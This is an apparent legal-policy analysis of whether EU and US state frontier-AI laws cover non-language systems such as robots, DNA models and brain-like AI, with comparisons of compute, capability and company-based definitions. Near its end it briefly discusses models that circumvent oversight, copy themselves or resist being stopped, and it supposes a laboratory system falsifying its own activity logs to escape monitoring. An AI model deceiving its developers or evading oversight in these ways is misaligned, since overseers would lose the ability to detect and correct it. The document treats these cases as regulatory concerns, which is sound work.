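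A developer needs a new transparency report before it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but a model that learns every day never has an obvious new version. Large frontier developers have to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a change is substantial. A large developer could promise a new report whenever the model acquired a dangerous skill, such as designing toxins, or whenever its score on a standard test rose by a certain amount. Smaller frontier developers would have to work out what "substantially" means without a framework.

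### What people who expect brain-like AI say about the risks

In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Byrnes argues that a new kind of AI could look unimpressive until shortly before it overtakes people, and that it might need far less computing power than language models. If he is right, regulators might get little warning, and laws that apply only above a training-compute threshold could miss the system he is most worried about. He writes mainly about technical safety and does not appear to have analysed these legal definitions.

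Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the brain-research company Numenta, also thinks AI should work more like the brain, but he is less worried about its dangers. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that a machine modelled on the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning, would not want to survive or dominate unless someone gave it those drives. Even if he is right, this addresses only part of the case for regulation, because a system with no desires could still help someone make a chemical weapon, one of the risks California's law covers.

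Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that brain-like AI would stay small. He argues that, over 70 years of research, general methods that used more computing power repeatedly beat systems that people had built their own knowledge into. If this pattern continues, companies would scale up a successful brain-like algorithm as they scaled up language models, and their systems might pass the thresholds. The first such system would still fall below them if Byrnes is right about how little compute it needs. Scaling up would also not bring a system over the thresholds if it ran on hardware whose operations the laws do not count.

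*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* gives a practical reason for writing rules around current technology: large neural networks are the systems most in need of effective regulation now. The paper acknowledges that this makes its narrow definition less future-proof. For fast-changing fields, it recommends laws that describe what a technology does rather than how it works. The EU definition mostly follows that advice, except that it leaves "AI model" undefined. The state definitions depart from it by requiring training, a data set and a particular kind of arithmetic, all of which a brain-like system might lack.

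## What else can keep a system out, and which rules would still apply to it?

A developer may have few or no duties even when its system fits the description of a general-purpose or foundation model. It may have used too little compute, earned too little revenue, kept the model off the EU market or used it only for research. The rules that still apply are mostly ordinary product and consumer law and, in the EU, rules about particular uses of AI. Very few of these rules require a developer to look for dangerous abilities in a model before it harms anyone.

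### Compute and revenue

At the chip speed and price assumed earlier (400 trillion useful operations a second and $2 per chip-hour), reaching the compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would cost about $14 million and $139 million. A company that spent $50 million on training a general-purpose robot model would use about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU would presume that the model has systemic risk, so the company would have to evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The company would have no duties under the California, New York and Illinois acts, because a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model.

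The $500 million revenue test for the heavier state duties includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies linked by control, such as a parent and its subsidiary. Google DeepMind must therefore count Alphabet's revenue, but an independent start-up would not normally count the revenue of an investor with a small stake. The test also applies with a delay, so a start-up whose robot became a bestseller in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

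Investment does not count as revenue, and several of the companies betting on non-language systems are young and well funded. Ineffable Intelligence, for example, could spend $417 million of its investors' money on the general agent imagined earlier and still escape the duty to publish a safety framework. New York's original act would have treated it as a large developer because it would have spent more than $100 million on training. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced this compute-based test with the revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any after that.

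The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That is a good reason to exempt a small company with a small model, but a weaker reason to be lenient with a small company that has just trained one of the largest models in the world.

### Models that stay off the EU market

The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to a provider that places one on the EU market. The European Commission interprets this as first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Online services, downloads and copies installed on a customer's own computers all count. A robot manufacturer that develops its own model can't avoid the duties by selling only finished robots, because the model counts as placed on the market when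 the robots are.

A developer outside the EU can keep its model out by clearly excluding distribution and use there. If a German manufacturer builds the model into its robots anyway and sells them in the EU, the Commission would treat the manufacturer as the model's provider. The manufacturer would then have to document a model that somebody else trained, so it would be wise to get the information it needs before signing a contract.

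A non-profit developer might argue that it is not engaged in a commercial activity. The Arc Institute, for example, could say that it published the DNA model Evo 2 to advance science. The argument would be harder for Nvidia to make, since it helped build Evo 2 and offers it through its commercial BioNeMo platform.

### Research, universities and the military

The EU definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping, but only until they reach the market. But a company that plans to release a model that will take more than 10^25 FLOP to train may have to notify the Commission before training is complete.

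Article 2(6) of the AI Act contains a more lasting exemption, for models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. The company behind the imaginary chemistry laboratory system might rely on it, since its customers would use the system to do research. But the word "sole" is a problem for a general system. If customers also used it to check the quality of paint leaving a factory, research would not be its only purpose. The company would have a better argument for a version that could only plan and run experiments. No court appears to have decided how far the exemption covers commercial research tools.

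New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. According to the amended act published by the New York State Senate, the exemption also covers Empire AI, a consortium that gives researchers there shared computing power. California's SB 53 has no equivalent exemption.

The AI Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

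### Models that a company uses only internally

The state acts are stricter than EU law about models that never leave the company. A person becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, whether or not anyone else uses it. A large frontier developer must explain in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also review its safeguards when it decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company.

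The three states handle these internal risks in nearly the same way. The summaries large developers send to a state office are confidential. In California, a developer can replace the normal three-month schedule with another reasonable one by notifying the office in writing, while in New York and Illinois the office must agree to the change. The Illinois General Assembly delayed the framework duty until 2028. In all three states, the form for reporting a critical safety incident must record whether the incident involved internal use.

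The developer has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, that is, makes it available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation (or, in Illinois, research). The public may therefore never learn that an internal model exists. A start-up with little revenue and an unreleased frontier model would not have to write a framework or send summaries either. It would mainly have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

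The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A drug company that used an unreleased laboratory system to develop medicines it sold in Europe would probably meet this test. An AI company that used an unreleased agent only to help design its next model could argue that this use does not meet the test.

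Either company could also challenge the test itself. The act's definition requires a "supply" of the model, and a company that keeps a model to itself may not have supplied it to anyone. Recital 97 supports the Commission's position, but the Court of Justice does not allow a recital to override an article.

### When can the Commission bring in a smaller model?

The Commission can still designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it has to offer reasons that have arisen since the designation.

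The Commission must decide that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. According to the Commission, that standard will rise as AI improves, so a model that would have qualified in 2025 might not qualify in 2027. A robot model might score below leading language models on ordinary tests, but Annex XIII also lists reach as a criterion. The act presumes a high impact on the market once a provider has made its model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A supplier of models for warehouse robots could reach that number even if its model cannot generate text.

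However, as with biological models, the Commission can designate only a model that is already general-purpose under Article 3(63). A warehouse model that could only stack boxes could not be designated, however many customers it had. The doubts about "significant generality" are more serious for dangerous non-language models than for harmless ones, because the Commission cannot use this power on a model that falls outside the definition.

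California officials have no similar power over a model below 10^26 operations. If such a model became dangerous, the state legislature expected to deal with it through "additional legislation". New York and Illinois did not create a designation power either.

### A general robot trained with 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue sells the household robot described earlier in Munich, San Francisco, New York and Chicago. The robot produces only movements, and training its model took 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $1.4 million at the prices above. The table assumes that the New York and Illinois acts have taken effect.

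| Law | Is the model covered? | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| EU, first set of duties | It fails the Commission's criterion on output, but is covered if it is general and competent enough | If covered: documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content |
| EU, systemic risk | Not presumed, because compute is a tenth of the threshold | Nothing extra, unless the model is general-purpose and either matches the most advanced models or is designated |
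| California | Probably a foundation model, but not a frontier model, because compute is a hundredth of the threshold | Nothing under SB 53 |
| New York | Same | Nothing under the RAISE Act |
| Illinois | Same | Nothing under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |

The company's revenue makes no difference, because the states apply the $500 million test only to developers of frontier models. Illinois's borrowed definition of artificial intelligence is unlikely to matter either. The definition, as Morrison Foerster reproduces it, includes systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", so it should cover robots as well as chatbots.

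California and Illinois encourage only frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller foundation models. A company whose largest model took 10^24 FLOP to train is not a frontier developer, so even this voluntary provision does not apply to it.

If the company has also trained a frontier chatbot, California's whistleblower protections would cover an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents who reports a specific and substantial catastrophic danger from the robot model. Those protections define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, with no minimum compute. The company could not legally retaliate against the employee, but it still would not have to publish a safety framework for the robot.

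The company would have fewer EU duties if it released the model as open source. A provider that publishes its model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not need to write the technical documentation or appoint an EU representative, but it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of training content. A licence that allowed only non-commercial use would not qualify, even if a research group considered its model open.

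### What still applies in the EU

Most of the AI Act's other rules concern AI systems and how people use them, so they do not depend on whether the underlying model is general-purpose. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed many of these rules in the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table gives the current dates.

| Rules | Examples | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | Reading employees' emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
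| New prohibitions | Generating intimate images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; marking artificial audio, images, video and text | 2 August 2026, but 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on sale |
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems | Recruitment, education, biometrics, credit | 2 December 2027 |
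| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Medical devices, toys | 2 August 2028 |

These dates come from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same dates for the new prohibitions, the high-risk rules and the grace period for marking.

The prohibitions and transparency rules matter most for systems that generate media or monitor people. The provider of a world model that produces realistic video has to mark the output as artificial, however the model was trained. The provider could also break the new prohibition unintentionally. Cooley explains that the ban applies if a system lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it to produce the forbidden images without major technical changes. This rule applies to a small company with a narrow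 video generator just as it does to a large company.

These rules would barely apply to the household robot. It produces no media to mark, and few users would need to be told that it is an AI system. Cooking and cleaning are not among the listed high-risk uses. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so software that only helps users or improves performance does not automatically make a product high-risk. A program that chose the robot's recipes would probably fall outside that definition, but one that stopped its arm from hitting a child would be harder to exclude.

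Robots are also machines, and legislators have moved the high-risk requirements for machinery out of the AI Act. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, including duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial guide to the Omnibus, reports that these requirements should apply by 2 August 2028. Robot manufacturers may eventually face fairly detailed safety rules, but those rules will cover the machine rather than everything its model could learn to do.

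The gap is larger for the laboratory system. Planning chemical experiments is not a listed high-risk use, even though helping someone make a weapon is among the dangers that legislators worried about most. From December 2027, the high-risk rules would require a school that used a simple program to grade entrance exams to keep records and arrange human oversight. They would not require the same of a company using a laboratory system that could design nerve agents, unless it also used the system in a listed area or as part of a regulated product.

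An exclusion can also change which regulator supervises a system. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises most AI systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models. If the model inside a computer-using agent is not general-purpose, national authorities supervise the agent instead. Those authorities may know much more about product safety than about testing agents.

People injured by an excluded system can still seek compensation. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product, regardless of how much compute was used to train it, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

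### What still applies in California, New York and Illinois

The California and New York acts expressly leave duties under other laws in place but do not name those laws. For a household robot, the most important of them would be product liability law. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a case about a home power tool that threw a piece of wood at its owner's head, the California Supreme Court held a manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of negligence. Courts in New York and Illinois later adopted similar rules. A robot is plainly a product, but a model that customers use over the internet is less clearly one because courts have traditionally applied these rules to physical goods. A person injured by such a model could still sue for negligence.

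California has strengthened such claims. Since January 2026, under AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law uses the same broad description of artificial intelligence as SB 53 and has no compute threshold, so it covers the household robot, the chemistry system and even a chess program, if one harmed someone.

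State consumer law would also apply. The main statutes are California's Unfair Competition Law, section 349 of New York's General Business Law and the Illinois Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act. A manufacturer that advertised its robot as safe around children while hiding test results that showed otherwise could face a lawsuit under any of them. Federal law requires a company that sells consumer products to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard.

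A customer injured by a robot loses little if the robot's model falls below the frontier threshold. The New York and Illinois acts do not let private individuals sue over violations, and only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the customer would rely on ordinary liability law either way. People whom a warning might have protected from injury lose more.

### The duties that disappear

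The duties to prepare for loss of control would not apply to an excluded system. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, and recital 110 mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves. State law requires large frontier developers to address models that circumvent oversight in their safety frameworks. For an excluded system, the closest substitute is the EU requirement that people be able to oversee and stop a high-risk system. This helps if the system behaves as its designers expected, but it does not require anyone to find out whether the system would resist being stopped.

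The rules on model evaluation would also not apply to an excluded system. The European Commission expects providers of models with systemic risk to use standardised tests and adversarial testing. Large frontier developers in the three states have to describe how they check for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The maker of an excluded household robot would still test whether the robot dropped knives or overheated, since product law gives it good reason to. But no general rule would require the maker to test whether the same model could break into a computer network or operate dangerous laboratory equipment.

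Only some incident-reporting duties would still apply. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents, and US federal law already requires reports about hazardous consumer products. But these duties depend on how the system is used or whether a product is hazardous. The state frontier laws also require a report, even if nobody has been hurt, when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Those laws would not cover the laboratory system if its training had taken 10^24 FLOP, so if it falsified its own activity logs during an experiment, its developer could fix the problem without telling any of the three states.

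## How can the definitions be changed if the technology changes?

Officials can adjust parts of the EU rules within months, but only legislators can change the wording that determines whether a non-language system is a general-purpose or foundation model. The European Commission can rewrite its guidelines and change the compute threshold for systemic risk. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and legislators did not ask it to review the definition of "foundation model", which raises the most doubts about unusual systems.

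| What could change | Who can change it | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, including the indicative criterion | The Commission alone | Months; the 2025 version took three from consultation to final text |
| The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting time, then three to six months for objections |
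| Article 3(63) of the AI Act | The Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Eight months for the 2026 Omnibus, more than three years for the original act |
| Any definition in SB 53 | California's legislature and governor | Under nine months for SB 53 itself, then usually a wait until 1 January |
| Any definition in the New York and Illinois acts | The state's legislature and governor | New York signed its replacement definition about three months after the original |

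### What the Commission can change by itself

The guidelines are the easiest part to change. The Commission could add robot movements to the outputs in its criterion, or publish an example of a broad robot model that counts as general-purpose. Either step would remove much of the doubt about the household robot, and neither needs a vote in Parliament. But the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, so the Court of Justice could reject an example that went beyond the act.

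The Commission has a stronger power on systemic risk. Article 51(3) allows it to amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators through a delegated act, a binding measure that it adopts under a power given to it by legislators. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The power lasts until August 2029 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal. The Commission does not appear to have used the power by early December 2026.

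The Commission could arguably use a delegated act to set a lower threshold for models trained on DNA, as President Biden's order did. But neither a lower threshold nor designation would cover a model that does not meet the definition in Article 3(63). The EU treaties also reserve the "essential elements" of a law for legislators, and a definition that determines which companies have duties is almost certainly one of them.

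The Commission can also use the same power to exclude systems. The legislators named better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP because leading language models had grown, the $50 million robot model described earlier, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would no longer be presumed to have systemic risk, although it would be no safer.

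### Rewriting Article 3(63)

Changing the definition itself requires the full legislative procedure. This can be quick, as it was for the Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which became law the following July. But the legislators had a deadline, because the high-risk rules they wanted to postpone were due to apply in August. A proposal to clarify the status of robot models would not be as urgent unless something had gone wrong.

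The act also has scheduled reviews. As adopted in 2024, Article 112 requires the Commission to report on certain subjects, including supervision and transparency, by August 2028, and on the whole act by August 2029. The Commission must propose amendments if necessary, taking account of developments in technology. None of these reviews is specifically about Article 3(63), and no proposal to amend that provision seems to be pending, but the Commission can propose one at any time.

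### California's yearly review

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the Department of Technology must review three definitions by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and recommend any changes they need. They are the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definitions of "foundation model" and "artificial intelligence model".

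The department can't easily fill this gap by redefining "frontier model", because it is instructed to make that term apply to "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". It could recommend a way to count the computation analogue chips do, since that concerns the compute test, but recommending the removal of the words "trained on a broad data set" would go beyond its instructions. It could still mention the problem in its report, and legislators can amend any of the definitions.

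The California Department of Technology collected public comments until 1 June 2026. The form on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page had a heading for each of the three definitions and one for optional input, where a robotics researcher could have commented on the term "foundation model". The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page in its register of agency reports, listed no recommendations in August 2026, and the department seems to have published none by early December.

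The yearly review is more likely to narrow the law than to broaden it. A fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the review as a response to this "scope creep". The natural remedy is to raise the threshold, and the new level would depend largely on language models, because they account for most of the largest training runs.

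A higher threshold would make the law less likely to cover non-language systems. If legislators raised it to 10^27 operations, the general agent imagined earlier, trained with 3 × 10^26, would fall outside the law. At the prices assumed before, a developer would have to spend about $1.4 billion on computing to pass the new threshold, more than Ineffable Intelligence raised in April 2026. An agent can become more dangerous every year even if its training compute falls further behind that of frontier models.

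### The power California's attorney general lost

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier version of SB 53 that would have let the attorney general change the law's scope directly. From 2027, the attorney general's regulations would have defined "large developer", with the 10^26 test as the fallback if there were no regulations. By September, according to the committee, the bill's drafters had replaced this power with the department's yearly recommendations, one of several changes they made to address opposition. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have let a state agency reset its thresholds, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

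The loss has limited importance for non-language systems because the attorney general could have changed which companies were large developers but not what a foundation model was. If he found that smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, he would have had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law to cover them.

The enacted law keeps a small part of this idea in its finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day need further legislation. The finding does not mention new kinds of system, and no official has a duty to tell legislators when such legislation is needed.

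### The next chance to amend the law

California's legislators may revisit SB 53 in 2027. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations for independent oversight, emergency shutdowns and limits on AI that designs its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, but a two-thirds majority can make it effective immediately.

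The governor's office mostly highlighted new duties, but who has them will depend on the definition legislators choose. The office said the state should set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, this would give the maker of the household robot safety duties under California's AI law for the first time. If legislators used the term "frontier model" instead, the robot would still not be covered.

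The proposed limit on AI that designs its successors raises the same issue. A reinforcement-learning agent might be able to improve its own design without producing a sentence. If the limit applied only to frontier models, the developer could argue that the agent isn't one because it never trained on a data set. Legislators could avoid this argument by applying the limit to any AI system that can design its successors.

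*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says California still has to decide which companies to cover as it implements SB 53. The report predicts that this and other early choices will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

### What can New York and Illinois officials change?

Regulators can probably clarify the definitions but not extend them. New York's new office, DIGIT, can make rules to carry out the RAISE Act. It might explain, for example, that a "broad data set" includes an AI agent's recorded experience. But it probably could not lower the threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^24. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down an agency's restrictions on indoor smoking because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature.

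Illinois courts also reject agency rules that enlarge a statute. An Illinois agency that wanted to cover a new kind of AI would therefore need to ask the General Assembly to amend the definition, unless a fair reading of the definition already covered it.

### Would compute alone be a better test?

Legislators could also choose a different kind of definition, and California's criteria for the Department of Technology are a fair way to compare the options. A definition does better on these criteria if it is simple, developers can apply it before training, and outsiders can verify it. "Foundation model" does rather badly on all three when a system learns by trial and error, but the department's yearly review does not cover that term.

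A test based only on compute would remove the disputes about broad data and general output. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, takes this approach with a threshold of 10^26 operations. It would cover a general agent whether or not the agent had a data set. It would also cover a giant chess program, which seems unnecessary. According to Tam's article *United States*, from late November 2026, neither this bill nor the other bipartisan federal proposals are law.

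South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes close to a compute test. It places safety duties on developers of AI systems trained with more compute than a presidential decree specifies. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. The act defines AI by human abilities, and understanding language is only one example, alongside learning and perception. The government can change the compute threshold by amending the decree, without a vote in the National Assembly.

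A compute test is easy to apply before training, although the doubts about counting simulators would remain. Outsiders can estimate the total compute only if they know roughly how many chips ran and for how long. The test would also miss the household robot, Evo 2 and any brain-like system that needed little compute. A lower threshold for models trained on biological data would bring in Evo 2, but legislators would have to anticipate each dangerous field.

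### Would it be better to measure what a model can do?

A capability test would suit dangerous specialised models best. Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues discussed measuring capability in a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre. SB 53 was meant to put into practice the advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the report recommended thresholds that account for a model's capabilities, number of commercial users and level of risk, as well as compute. Its March draft, quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*, called for thresholds to be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification".

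Legislators could adapt a list from the July 2025 version of SB 53, which defined a "dangerous capability" as a foundation model's capacity to do certain things, such as help make a chemical weapon. The list is roughly the same as the one in the current definition of catastrophic risk. A new law that covered any AI model with one of these capacities could reach the altered drug-design program described earlier, which SB 53 does not cover.

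But a developer can't apply a capability test before training, and a law that depended on test results would reward companies that never looked.

Legislators could reduce this problem by using compute to decide who must test and the test results to decide who has further duties. The compute threshold would have to be below 10^24 FLOP to cover the household robot. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have covered at least the 201 models that Epoch AI counted by July 2025. A training run of that size costs only about $139,000 at the prices assumed earlier, which many universities could afford, so the first round of tests would have to be cheap.

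### Would it be better to regulate the company?

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that lawmakers should regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, instead of individual models. The law might apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research passed a certain amount. It would then cover the company's robot controllers, world models and game-playing agents as well as its chatbots, and nobody would have to decide whether any of them was a foundation model.

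The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) describes a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission to regulate "frontier AI companies". The measure defined such companies as entities that do substantial AI research and development in California and meet certain thresholds of scale.

A spending test is predictable because a company usually knows its budget before it starts training. Outsiders would find it harder to check, because listed companies don't always separate AI from the rest of their published research spending, and start-ups publish very little. SB 53 exempts a start-up with no revenue from its heavier duties, even if it has more than $1 billion from investors, but a spending test would at least cover it. The test would miss a small laboratory with one dangerous biological model.

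Australia is considering wording that refers to the state of the art. On 10 November 2026 its government announced mandatory protections for companies developing "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The announcement included no thresholds or draft legislation. This wording can't go out of date and doesn't favour language models, but a robotics company would struggle to tell whether its best robot was at the cutting edge of AI or only of robotics.

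| Basis of the definition | Non-language systems it would reach | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's present wording | Large general ones, with doubts about learning from experience | Compute yes, generality not always | No | Partly |
| Compute alone | All large ones, even narrow ones | Yes | Mostly | Only with information about chips and time |
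| Measured capability | Any with suitable tests, including small ones | No | No | Yes, with access to the model |
| The company's spending | All those from big spenders | Yes | Fairly | Partly |
| The cutting edge of technology | Unclear | No | No | Only by argument |

### Should the wording be narrow or broad?

The main argument for narrow wording is certainty. A company that faces a $1 million penalty should be able to tell whether the law applies to it. A regulator with few staff can also supervise a handful of developers better than several hundred. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes the case in its title, but adds that the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. Another argument is that legislators know little about systems nobody has built, and may write rules that fit them badly.

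The argument for broad wording is that amending a narrow definition takes time. Suppose a company released a very capable brain-like system in February 2027, and California's legislators passed an ordinary bill to cover it that September. The new duties would normally start in January 2028, eleven months after the release. That would be too slow if Steven Byrnes is right that such systems might give little warning.

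How broad a definition should be depends partly on the duty it triggers. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) praised the working group for recognising that different policies need different criteria for inclusion. Publishing a page about a model's abilities and intended uses costs little, so legislators could apply that duty widely. A yearly independent audit costs much more, so a definition that mistakenly covered hundreds of small developers would do real damage.

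The trade-off is also less severe because a definition can cover many training methods and still apply only to large models. California could state that a data set includes experience a system generates for itself, and that the state's compute test includes equivalent work on unconventional hardware. Neither change would affect a company that trained only small models.

Small but dangerous systems are harder to cover, because any size threshold that included them would also include many harmless ones. A state could copy the EU's power to designate individual models, without limiting it to general-purpose ones. A company could not be sure before training that its model would escape designation, but it would have no extra duties until an official had examined the model and given reasons.
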